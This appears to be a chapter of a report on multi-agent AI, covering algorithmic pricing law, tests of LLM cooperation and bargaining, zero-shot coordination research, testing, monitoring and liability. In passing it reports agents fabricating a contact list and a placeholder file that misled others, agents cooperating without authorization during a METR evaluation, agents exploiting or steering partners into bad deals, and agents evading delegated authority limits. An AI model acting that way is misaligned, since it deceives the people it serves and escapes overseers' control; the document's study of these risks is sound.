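American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on prices, but it allows each to watch the others' prices and raise its own. Two pricing agents that independently learn to keep prices high may therefore break no law. European regulators hold firms responsible for what their pricing software does, but they also generally need evidence of some form of coordination.

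Software that pools competitors' data is easier to prosecute. The U.S. Justice Department accused RealPage, whose software recommends rents, of using landlords' confidential data to align rents. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would let RealPage train its models on confidential data only if the data is at least 12 months old. New York has restricted such software since December 2025. Since January 2026, California has banned firms from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade and from coercing others into following the algorithm's prices.

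Using the same software isn't enough to break antitrust law. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a case against Las Vegas hotels that had separately licensed the same pricing program. Two shops that rent the same language model may be in a similar position, even if the model advises both to be patient.

### Tests of sharing and bargaining

Language models trained to reason at length can cooperate less than ordinary models. In a 2025 study, Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado gave each agent 100 points to keep or put into a shared pool that would double and be split equally. OpenAI's GPT-4o shared in 96% of cases, while o1, a reasoning model, shared in only 20%. In a repeated game by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, agents could also give up some of their own payoff to reward or punish one another. Several reasoning models again contributed little, while some ordinary models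 sustained high contributions.

With four players, a player who shares a point gets only half a point back. Keeping the points is therefore the best choice in a single round, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but a poor one when the same agents will meet again.

Agents can also fail to cooperate when they meet repeatedly. Elif Akata and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play many short repeated games. In the prisoner's dilemma, once a partner had defected, GPT-4 defected in every later round, even if the partner cooperated from then on. In a game where two players prefer different meeting places, it kept choosing the one it preferred and did not learn to take turns. It did better when the researchers had it predict the other player's move before choosing its own. Other researchers try to teach agents such skills during training, and some of their methods take account of how a partner learns.

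Bargaining tests measure how much value a deal creates and who gets it. In 2025, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for agents, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations. Agents with warm instructions did better on all the main measures, including whether they reached a deal. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share. Some entrants also tried to trick the other side's agent into revealing its private limits, a tactic that has no close equivalent in negotiations between people.

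The quality of an owner's agent can affect the price the owner pays. Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models buy and sell consumer goods for simulated clients, and stronger models tended to get better deals from weaker ones. Some buying agents also spent more than their budget. In Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Microsoft researchers published the same year, customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave sellers 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. These models are now all at least a generation old, and newer ones may bargain more carefully. But if buyers' agents keep accepting first offers, sellers will have more reason to reply quickly than to improve their offers.

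## Training agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners

A robotaxi on a public street or a buyer's agent in an online market will often meet agents that other companies built. Developers can rarely train their agent with those agents beforehand, so they often train it against copies of itself. This method, self-play, produced superhuman programs for chess, go and poker, but it works much less well when an agent has to cooperate with an unfamiliar partner.

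### Private conventions

In self-play, one program controls every player and improves by reinforcement learning. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why this method suits contests better than teamwork. When an opponent makes a move the program did not expect, the mistake usually helps the program, but the same mistake by a partner hurts both players.

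Agents trained by self-play also stop exploring too early. Once an agent and its copy have found a convention that works, neither gains by trying another, so the agent gets no practice with partners who use a different one. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, for example, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) used the same method to train 12 agents separately to play Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another hints. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with the partners they had trained with, but 2.52 with one another. One agent hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while another took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

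Researchers call the second kind of score cross-play. It measures zero-shot coordination, in which separately trained agents have to work together when they first meet, with no chance to agree on anything beforehand.

### The lever game

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one without communicating. If they pull the same lever, they both get its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

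A pair trained by self-play settles on one of the nine, say lever 4, and earns 1 every time. Another pair might settle on lever 7. When players from separately trained pairs meet, each has in effect picked one of the nine levers at random, so they match one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average. They would earn far more by pulling the lever with a reward of 0.9, because it is the only one that both can single out.

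Other-play is a change to self-play that leads agents to this choice. The designer lists the game's symmetries, which are the ways to relabel it without changing anything that matters. Here these are the ways to shuffle the nine equal levers. In every training round, the program shuffles the labels separately for each player. An agent that always pulls "lever 4" now finds that its partner's "lever 4" is usually a different lever, while the 0.9 lever stays the same for both. If each player pulls that lever with probability p and otherwise picks among the nine at random, the expected payoff is

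0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9

which is 0.11 at p = 0 and reaches its maximum, 0.9, at p = 1. The odd lever would still be the best choice if it paid only 0.12.

In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways to rearrange the five colours. Adding other-play raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Also training the agents to predict which of their own cards were playable raised the score to 22.07, compared with 17.65 for that training without other-play.

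Hu and colleagues then had 20 members of a board game club play one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The sample is small, but 15 of the 20 players scored higher with the other-play agent and three scored lower. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so a good cross-play score with such similar agents is weak evidence of how well an agent will play with people.

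The method assumes that the designer knows the symmetries and that the partner's designer has also prepared for unfamiliar partners. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, note that finding a game's symmetries is computationally hard. They instead train a series of agents in which each level learns to play well with the level below. Hu and colleagues had tried this without success, but Cui and colleagues got competitive results by training all the levels at once. Nobody supplies a list of symmetries for a real street. When two cars meet at a narrow gap, a feature of the street, such as a passing space on one side only, would serve the same purpose as the odd lever.

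### Cooking with people

Most experiments with human partners use a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, plate it and deliver it. Both get 20 points for each soup. Some kitchens are so cramped that the cooks block each other, and in others they have to pass ingredients across a counter.

Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people online and paired each with one of three kinds of agent in five kitchens. One kind had trained by self-play, one in a population of agents that trained together, and one with a model of human play. The researchers recorded about 16 human games per kitchen and made the model by imitating half of them. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the other agents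 tended to keep walking one way round, bumping into the person until the person gave way.

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that agents struggle with unfamiliar partners partly because a stranger's slightly different timing puts them in positions they have never practised, so clashing conventions are not the only cause. The researchers trained ten agents by ordinary self-play, and ten more whose practice games started from positions that had come up when agents from different runs played together. Neither group trained with a partner from another run.

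| Kitchen | Ordinary, own partner | Ordinary, stranger | Varied starts, own partner | Varied starts, stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In Counter Circuit, the score with an unfamiliar partner rose from about three soups to seven without any shared convention. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked is a poor test of coordination, and they built a new version in which one cook has information the other lacks. Their case is strong for pairs of agents, but they did not test human partners in this comparison. A gap of 44 points or more remains in two kitchens, and conventions may still explain part of it.

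### Varied partners

Another remedy is to train an agent with many different partners. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced one such method, fictitious co-play, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They first trained 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random start, and saved a copy of each at the start of training, halfway through and at the end. They then froze these 96 copies and trained a new agent to get the best score with all of them. The partners differed in their conventions because they had different random starts, and in skill because they were saved at different stages of training.

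Including unskilled partners in training mattered most. With a simulated human partner, the new agent's team delivered 10.6 soups per game, but 4.7 when the agent had trained without beginners and half-trained partners. Increasing the number of training agents from 4 to 32 raised deliveries from 8.4 to 10.6, and increasing it further to 128 added almost nothing.

In the human test, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mix of agents. They delivered more soups with the fictitious co-play agent than with any other, including one trained on human data, and they preferred it as a partner. The human-data agent may have been easy to beat because the researchers had recorded only five human games per kitchen, compared with about 16 for Carroll and colleagues. Both teams used half of their data for the training partner.

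The 96 partners also all had the same goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the efficient choice but a person prefers to make tomato soup. A fictitious co-play agent, trained with partners that worked in different ways but all made onion soup, spoils the tomato soup.

Random starts may also produce similar partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes CoMeDi, a method that trains partners to follow different conventions. In a user study in the ring-shaped kitchen, it was the only method to beat the average score with an expert human partner. The margin was barely significant (p = 0.045), and results from one kitchen are limited evidence.

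### Varied kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained agents by self-play and varied the kitchen rather than the partners, using a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ layouts. These agents did well in 100 new kitchens, even with partners from separate training runs. Agents trained by fictitious co-play with 96 partners in a single kitchen delivered nothing in the new ones. A fixed routine such as "walk to the third cell and turn left" fails when the room changes, so training across kitchens favours more general habits, such as getting out of the way.

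Jha and colleagues tested this with 80 people in two kitchens that were new to the cross-kitchen agent but that its rivals had trained in. It scored higher than fictitious co-play but lower than E3T, the leading method for a single kitchen. People nevertheless rated it a better partner than E3T. It collided with them least often, and the researchers suggest that it delivered fewer soups because it gave way. A city that judged automated cars only by traffic flow would probably choose an agent like E3T, despite its more frequent collisions.

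Training in varied surroundings does not always seem to remove the need for varied partners. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a simple game in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. The cross-environment agent coped with new goal positions but did worse with new partners, so it had still picked up private conventions. An agent trained with both varied partners and varied surroundings scored about twice as high when both the partner and the surroundings were new. This agent also practised predicting what would happen next, which requires some grasp of what the partner is about to do.

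That agent outperformed five others when paired with 73 human partners, in the same two kitchens that Jha and colleagues had used. E3T was not among the five, so the study does not show whether the combined method also matches the best single-kitchen agent.

### Ad hoc teamwork

These agents all prepare before they meet their partners. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent joins teammates it did not train with, whose methods may be quite different, and must work out during the task how to be useful to them. For example, a robot might join a group of unfamiliar robots for a football match. Peter Stone and colleagues set ad hoc teamwork as a challenge in 2010. Hu and colleagues distinguish it from their own problem because the newcomer may learn during the task and its teammates need not have prepared for strangers.

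A common approach keeps a library of teammate types and updates the probability of each as the teammate acts. Suppose an automated car wants to merge and considers the driver alongside equally likely to be yielding or stubborn. Yielding drivers ease off in 80% of such moments and stubborn ones in 20%. If the driver eases off once, the probability that the driver is yielding rises to 80%. If the driver does it again, the probability rises to 94%, assuming the two moments are independent for a given type of driver. The method depends on the library containing the right type. Another agent could also exploit it by easing off twice and then closing the gap.

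### Partners with different goals

The discussion so far has assumed that agents share a reward. In the station game, the prisoner's dilemma between two robotaxi firms, parking away lowers a firm's payoff by 0.5 and raises its rival's by 1.5, so firms that learn only from their own profits will end up crowding the street.

The simplest remedy is to change the agent's reward. If the reward is the agent's own profit plus w times its rival's, parking away increases the reward when 1.5w is more than 0.5, so any w above one third is enough. This assumes that the agent can observe the rival's profit and that its owner accepts the loss. A selfish rival can easily exploit this agent by crowding every time, which earns the rival 1.5 a round and costs the generous firm 0.5.

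A better rule penalizes unequal results by subtracting β for every point the agent is ahead of the rival and α for every point it is behind. Against a firm that parks away, crowding earns 1.5 − 2β, so the agent does better by parking away if β is above 0.25. Against a firm that crowds, parking away earns −0.5 − 2α, so the agent crowds too and avoids being exploited. Edward Hughes and colleagues found in 2018 that rewards of this kind increased cooperation in several simulated dilemmas. But mutual crowding is still an equilibrium, and a rival that can understate its profits can make the agent appear to be ahead when it is behind.

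Learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2017, leaves the agent selfish but has it anticipate how its partner will learn. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy θ_A to raise its own value V_A(θ_A, θ_B), as if the other's policy θ_B were fixed. A LOLA agent instead raises

V_A(θ_A, θ_B + η · ∂V_B/∂θ_B)

where the added term is the step that B is about to take toward higher profit, and η is B's learning rate.

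Suppose that in the station game, whenever B parks away, firm A parks away in the next round with probability q, and otherwise crowds. Parking away costs B 0.5 now and earns it an average of 1.5q in the next round. If B values next-round profits at 90% of current ones, it will learn to park away once q is above 0.37. If B always crowds or ignores A's moves, an ordinary learner at A would find only that returning favours costs money, and q would fall. A LOLA agent takes into account that a higher q teaches B to park away, so it raises q. In the original experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners mostly defected, while two LOLA agents mostly cooperated in a pattern close to tit-for-tat.

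Basic LOLA assumes that the agent has access to its partner's policy and learning rule, or can estimate both from behaviour. It also assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA.

An agent can also use the same foresight to exploit its partner. If A sets q at 0.5, B still does best by parking away every time, but B earns an average of 0.25 a round while A earns 1.25. With full cooperation, each would have earned 1. Chris Lu and colleagues showed in 2022 that an agent could learn to exploit ordinary learners this way without access to their internal settings.

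Binding commitments change the payoffs instead of the learner. If both firms sign a contract that fines crowding by more than 0.5, parking away becomes the better choice whatever the other firm does. Phillip Christoffersen and colleagues let learning agents propose and accept such contracts in simulated games. This approach assumes that someone can detect crowding and collect the fine. A firm can also exploit loose wording by, for example, waiting one street outside the zone. An agent that can commit first can use its commitment as a threat. At the narrow gap, a car that provably cannot stop will always go first. Two petrol stations could also sign such a contract to keep prices high.

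### Tests with unseen partners

A developer who tests an agent only with its training partners will miss most of these weaknesses. Melting Pot, a set of games that Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind released in 2021, is designed to expose them. Developers train a group of agents in a multiplayer game, such as one in which players harvest a shared orchard. The test then mixes some of those agents with background players they have not played with before. These players may be helpful, greedy or quick to retaliate. The second version has more than 50 games and 250 such mixtures.

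The score is the average reward of the agents under test and excludes the background players' reward, so a group can score well in some of the mixtures by exploiting trusting strangers. A city that used such a test to license robotaxis would also need to measure their effects on everyone else.

Concordia does something similar in text. Each language-model agent describes what it wants to do, and another language model, the game master, decides what happens and tells the players. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest in which entrants' agents faced unfamiliar partners in situations ranging from haggling to collective action. The agents fell well short of reliable cooperation, especially where they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. The models tested are now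 old. Another weakness is that the game master may reward agents for well-written speeches rather than for the deals they reach.

### Language models as strangers

Language models have learned many human conventions, which might make it easy for them to coordinate with unfamiliar partners. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* tests this with a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Without an agreed code, Bob can't learn anything from the light, so he has to guess blindly and the pair scores 0 on average. Removing the wall guarantees them a net 5 points.

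Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, described any code as arbitrary but still used "on" for cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, treated dog as the natural meaning of "on". Alphabetical order isn't a reliable guide either, because in German the dog (*Hund*) comes before the cat (*Katze*). When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in about 5% of cases instead of 75%. It apparently assumed that a copy would use the same code, but the copies had no consistent code.

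Using a better model does not reliably fix this problem. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, chose the safe option while much larger ones did not. More reasoning effort helped Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

The proposed remedy borrows its idea from other-play. Developers would agree on a short written principle and put it in every agent's instructions. One version tells the agent to avoid any action that relies on a convention if a different convention would work equally well. In tests on nine small games, this reduced failures in six games for Grok 4.1 Fast and five for GPT-5.2. But it made the agents too cautious in games where they had time to develop a convention as they played. It also helped much less when the models wrote a program in advance to play for them, which is closer to how a robot or car would use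 a model.

Other recent work trains or tests the models directly. Tim Davidson and colleagues had 32 models solve mazes alone and in pairs, and found that good solo solvers often did much worse together, as CooperBench also found for programming. Letting the stronger model start recovered much of the loss. In mixed-motive settings, Dereck Piche and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning made language models more opportunistic, while a method derived from LOLA trained them to cooperate without being easy to exploit. Marta Emili García Segura and colleagues (2025) showed that language-model agents can also learn to steer a partner into a bad deal. Training agents to anticipate their partners is likely to lead to both cooperation and exploitation.

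### How much of this has left the laboratory

Evidence about driving still comes almost entirely from simulators. Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues showed in 2016 that an automated car could plan around how a human driver would react to it, for example by merging ahead of a driver who would then slow down, but their participants sat in a driving simulator. In 2025, researchers at Apple trained a driving policy by self-play over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, without human data, and it outperformed earlier systems on several simulated benchmarks. The simulated drivers varied in size, goals and aggressiveness, so the policy had in effect trained with varied partners, and its success is not a clear counterexample to the warnings about self-play. The learned controllers in the CIRCLES road test set their own car's speed and did not negotiate merges with anyone.

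From 2013, the RoboCup football tournament held drop-in matches in which robots from different universities had to play as one team, with little more in common than a simple message format. Hospitals have mostly avoided needing agents to work with unfamiliar partners. Delivery robots from different makers share lifts through a common framework, and in the diagnostic teams described earlier, one developer chose every agent and its role. There seems to be no published trial in which a clinical agent had to work with an unfamiliar agent from another developer.

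That pattern supports a common objection to this whole line of research. Strangers in a city cooperate because of traffic law, licences, insurance and the threat of fines, and the games include none of these. The games also lack serious stakes. Strouse and colleagues paid their participants ten cents per dish, and a collision in the kitchen wasted only a second or two. An agent that learns to give way after three collisions can do well in that game, but it would be unacceptable as a driver.

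*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* argues in response that success in such games is necessary but not sufficient for real coordination. This is a convincing reason to take failures seriously, but it gives no reason to trust a high score. If two agents can't recognize that they have no agreed code in a game with a cat, a dog and a light, a traffic code won't help them in situations it doesn't cover, and most traffic codes don't cover every case where vehicles meet between parked vans.

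Researchers can also put institutions into the games, as the work on contracts does. The written principle for language models is a small institution, since it works only if rival developers adopt the same one. The experiments assume that they do, without testing it. For the narrow gap, a rule giving priority to the car going uphill would cost less than any of these training methods, and a regulator could check it.

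## Testing, monitoring and responsibility for groups of agents

A regulator can check a priority rule by reading it, but has to test agents together to find out how they behave as a group. For example, a hospital might have one agent that can read patient records but can't send anything outside the hospital, and another that can email outside clinics but can't open records. Each would pass a privacy test alone, but the pair can leak a record if the first agent answers the second one's questions.

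In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) show formally that agents that are provably safe alone can be unsafe as a group. They also prove that no general procedure can predict whether an agent will ever run a dangerous program. Their proof uses an agent that starts a harmless program and runs a dangerous one only if the harmless one finishes. Predicting whether the agent will run the dangerous program therefore requires predicting whether the harmless one will finish, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. If memory and running time are limited, the question can be answered in principle, but the computation can take too long to be practical.

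These results are about all possible agents, so the hospital can still prove something narrower about its own pair of agents, for example that ordinary access software blocks every route from the records to the email agent. For general-purpose agents it has to rely on tests, and each kind of test misses something.

### From simulation to full deployment

Reid and colleagues recommend starting in a closed test environment with few agents and few permitted actions. The partners should also vary, which quickly increases the number of test runs. Five types of partner can form 70 different teams of four if types can repeat within a team. Language-model agents can behave differently each time they start from the same position, so each team needs many runs. At 100 runs per team, the total is 7,000, and a sixth type of partner raises it to 12,600.

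Simulation can expose clashing conventions and feedback loops without endangering anyone, but only among the partners included in it. Short runs also miss failures that take time to develop. Reid and colleagues describe one from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a chat. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people kept telling them it didn't exist.

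Fault injection means breaking something on purpose to see how the system copes. It is still uncommon in tests of agents. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares six earlier benchmarks, and five inject no faults while the sixth does so only partly. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran language-model teams more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks while losing, delaying or damaging some of their messages. Of the 15,882 faults that took effect, 80.2% ended in a failed task. About a fifth of the failures with complete records gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. That share rose to 76.2% when part of a message's content was missing, because the next agent could still read the message and carried on.

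How the agents were arranged mattered far more than which model they used. Under communication faults, a "flat" arrangement succeeded in 53.0% of runs, compared with 3.3% for a sequence of agents and 3.2% for a hierarchy. Switching to the flat arrangement fixed 19.3% to 27.0% of failed cases, while switching models fixed at most 4.5%. Flat teams did better mainly because the agent that needed the evidence could get it by another route. Recovery failed when the same fault affected every route. Researchers created these faults, so the figures don't measure how often such faults occur in normal use.

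Testers should pay most attention to faults that all the agents share, because testing each agent separately does not reveal how often they fail together. Suppose three agents check the same decision and each misses an error 5% of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it in one case in 8,000. If they also rely on one database that is wrong 1% of the time, all three miss it in at least one case in 100, which is at least 80 times as often.

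Agents sometimes share a weakness because they rely on the same evidence. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two agents that checked a suspicious email and correctly agreed that it was a fraud. Both had relied on a Discord account that the email's sender claimed to have taken over. If that claim had been true, their agreement would have given no assurance that they were right. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tests across deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure.

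A trial alongside existing practice, like the one recommended for the dementia-care system, gives the agents real cases but leaves the decisions to people or the old system. It shows how the agents handle messy real data and how many false alarms they raise. Reviewers should examine some of the cases where the agents and the staff agreed, since both may have been wrong. But the trial can't show what would follow from the agents' own actions. If a trial signal controller would have given the side street a green light and the real controller didn't, the next queue the trial controller observes results from the real controller's decision.

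Only a limited deployment, say in one district or on one ward, can reveal those effects, but it provides weak evidence about rare failures. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, its true probability could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A fleet that runs for 300 days without a fleet-wide outage could therefore still have a 1% chance of one each day, or three to four a year. Even with 100 cars, this counts as 300 trials rather than 30,000, because each day is only one trial for an outage that stops all the cars at once.

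The criteria for expansion should be written before deployment starts, when nobody yet has a good result to defend. For example, a city might let a fleet double only if the operator can simulate a blackout at the new size and clear the requests for help within five minutes. The group should repeat the earlier tests after adding a new model or partner or changing the shared software. Written criteria can't cover a harm that nobody measures, so the city also needs the power to halt expansion for other reasons.

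### Who can act at each level of governance

Reid and colleagues match controls to their three levels of governance. They offer these controls as options to consider and don't claim to have tested them together. The table shows some of the main ones.

| Governance | What could trigger a control | Who can act | Where one organization's reach ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Approval requests exceed what reviewers can handle, or a final result doesn't match the original task | The organization, over every agent | At the first agent from outside |
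| Federated | Total use of a shared resource passes a limit, or supposedly independent agents change prices together | Each organization over its own agents, and whoever runs the shared environment over the traffic between them | At other members' agents and internal records, and at deals already made |
| Open | An agent reaches its own spending or activity limit, or a partner behaves oddly | Each organization, over its own agents only | At everything beyond its own agents |

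One of the simplest and most useful controls under singular governance is to have agents hand over work on a form with fixed fields instead of in free text. Reid and colleagues give the example of a travel request that leaves out the departure airport. A booking agent reading free text assumes the traveler is leaving from head office and books the wrong flight, whereas an agent reading a form sees the empty field and asks. An organization can also leave singular governance without noticing. For example, a clinic that runs all its own agents no longer governs the whole group once a patient's personal assistant starts booking the appointments.

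Under federated governance, where several organizations share control, members need to test their agents together because none of them can accurately simulate the others' agents. The operator of the shared environment can ration a resource, delay transactions or pause all trading. Reid and colleagues advise keeping the exact triggers for these measures secret so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. In an open environment, nobody can stop a failure that spreads across several platforms. An organization there can either restrict its agent to a narrow job or join voluntary schemes for identity and reputation, most of which are still immature.

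### Logs and limits on authority

To reconstruct a failure, an investigator has to follow one case through every agent that handled it. Each log entry therefore needs the case number, the copy of the agent involved, the earlier entry that prompted it and the time. Recording how the receiver interpreted a message also helps, since the text alone won't show where a misunderstanding began. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that records normal and deliberately faulty runs in the same structure, so that engineers can compare them step by step.

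When several organizations are involved, each can sign the log of its own agents' actions and add it to a shared record that nobody can alter without being detected. The signature commits the organization to its account but doesn't prove that the account is true. Even with complete logs, investigators may not be able to identify a culprit, because some harms result from many reasonable actions rather than a decisive mistake.

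People who check each agent's logs separately can also miss a plan that several agents carry out together. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents had cooperated without authorization during an evaluation, which is a good reason to monitor the whole group.

Limits on an agent's authority must still apply when agents delegate tasks to one another. An agent without permission to do something may ask one that has it, and language models tend to treat such a request as legitimate. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each agent in the chain narrower powers than the one before, and checking permission again at every important action. In their example, a company authorizes a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A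 check just before the purchase would have prevented this, and a cooling-off period would have let the company cancel.

### When a stop causes harm

Stopping an orchestrator should also stop the agents it started, and a time limit should stop any that keep running. In office software, a sudden stop usually means only some lost work, but on a road or in a hospital ward it can injure someone. A robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane can block an ambulance, as the San Francisco blackout showed. If agents are switching a patient from one blood thinner to another, a stop after the old prescription ends and before the new one begins would leave the patient unprotected.

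Each task therefore needs a safe way to end. A traffic signal can return to fixed timings, and a car can finish crossing the junction before it pulls over. The ward's agents could stop accepting new tasks, complete any step that is dangerous to leave half done, and hand the rest to a named person.

That person needs time to take over. If stopping the agents leaves two nurses with 300 open tasks and each task takes five minutes, the nurses will need 12½ hours. If only 40 of the tasks depend on the faulty drug database and only those are stopped, the nurses will need 100 minutes.

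When to stop a group of agents also depends on who is available. Suppose stopping does 5 units of harm whether or not the alarm is real, and letting a faulty group continue does 50. Stopping is then better if the chance of a real fault is above 10%. On a night with few staff, stopping might do 25 units of harm, which raises the threshold to 50%. A fixed trigger copied from financial trading, where a pause rarely endangers anyone physically, would be a poor choice for a hospital.

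### Who answers for harm

Suppose a city traffic signal fails and a robotaxi stops at the junction to ask for help. Its operator has too few staff to respond promptly, so for ten minutes the car blocks an ambulance carrying a stroke patient. At the hospital, a physician approves an AI agent's mistaken advice, treatment starts an hour late, and the patient is left disabled.

In most legal systems, several parties can be liable for one injury. The car's maker may be liable for defective software, the operator for poor staffing, the city for poor maintenance, and the physician or hospital for care below the professional standard. The agents can't be defendants. The patient's lawyers have to show how each party contributed, and without linked logs they may be unable to separate the effects of the ten minutes from those of the hour.

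Say a court sets the damages at $1 million and assigns 30% each to the maker, the operator and the hospital, and 10% to the city. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full amount from any of them, and that party must then recover the others' shares. If each owes only its own share and the operator is bankrupt, the patient loses $300,000. American states differ on which rule applies, and many limit claims against cities. English law generally makes each party that causes the same injury liable for all of it. Contracts between the companies can move the cost among them but normally can't take away the patient's claim.

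| | Vehicles | Medical devices | AI in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Makers certify their own cars against federal standards, states regulate driverless services, and state law governs most injury claims | The Food and Drug Administration reviews many devices before sale, and its strictest form of approval blocks most state lawsuits against the maker | No general federal law on liability for AI |
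| EU | Authorities approve vehicle types before sale, and national law largely decides who pays after a crash | Independent bodies assess higher-risk devices before sale | The AI Act sets safety duties, but most of those for high-risk systems don't apply yet |
| UK | A 2018 law has the insurer pay the victim first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault | The national regulator oversees devices, and hospitals generally answer for their employees' negligence | No general AI law, so existing regulators and ordinary liability law apply |

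The UK has the clearest rules for cars. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government plans to bring fully into force in 2027, makes an authorized company responsible for how a self-driving car drives. But neither that act nor the 2018 law would settle the hospital's share of responsibility in the stroke case.

The EU has the most extensive liability rules for defective software. Its new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link. Courts must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products that connect to the product, which should help victims when two agents are harmless separately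 but dangerous together. The directive doesn't cover an operator's staffing or a physician's judgment, which remain matters of national law. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

None of these systems deals well with a group failure in which every product worked as designed and everyone acted reasonably. British motor insurers must pay the victim first, so an injured person doesn't have to wait while experts argue over logs. In other deployments, the organizations could agree in advance who will pay first and who is responsible for each part of the work.

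### The 2026 memo and the timing of standards

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* of 2 September 2026 introduces a policy memo based on a workshop with the Brookings Institution in Paris. The memo proposes action in five areas:

- Identify agents and models in ways that support accountability.
- Evaluate how agents behave with other systems, including whether they collude.
- Monitor them continuously, with automatic containment that works at machine speed.
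- Report incidents before they grow into wider failures.
- Use liability rules, insurance and purchasing standards as incentives for responsible behaviour.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026) reports on a workshop with 40 participants and announces a follow-up seminar on who should carry out each action. Speakers at the workshop included Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European committee on AI standards. Brookings' *Agentic AI Evaluation*, a joint program with two universities, is based on the premise that liability and oversight depend on being able to measure what agents do. On that view, evaluation should come first, because insurers can't price a risk that can't be measured.

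Technical standards for identifying agents are further along. Reid and colleagues consider the existing formats for digital credentials mature, but no widely trusted body issues such credentials to agents. They also warn that large vendors may adopt incompatible versions. They think shared identity systems and emergency stops are cheaper to build now than to add once many agents depend on other systems.

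Sifakis (2026), however, argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that companies are promoting agent protocols for commercial reasons before the technology is ready. He writes that the protocols let agents exchange messages but don't settle what they should communicate or how to make their interaction reliable. He also dismisses many official guidelines on responsible AI as impossible to implement. A standard adopted now could lock in an early design and let a company claim to be safe because it had completed the paperwork.

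His own figure for safety-critical systems, about one failure per 100 million hours, is an example of a standard that is hard to verify. To demonstrate that rate by testing alone, 3,000 cars would have to drive day and night for more than 11 years, or about 300 million hours in total, without a failure. A major software update could make much of that evidence obsolete.

This is a strong argument against certifying a group of agents as safe, but a much weaker one against standards for log formats, incident reports and stop signals. An inspector can check within days whether two companies' logs are compatible or whether a stop command reaches every agent. Standards bodies could start with these standards and wait to specify how whole groups must behave until tests can predict that behaviour.
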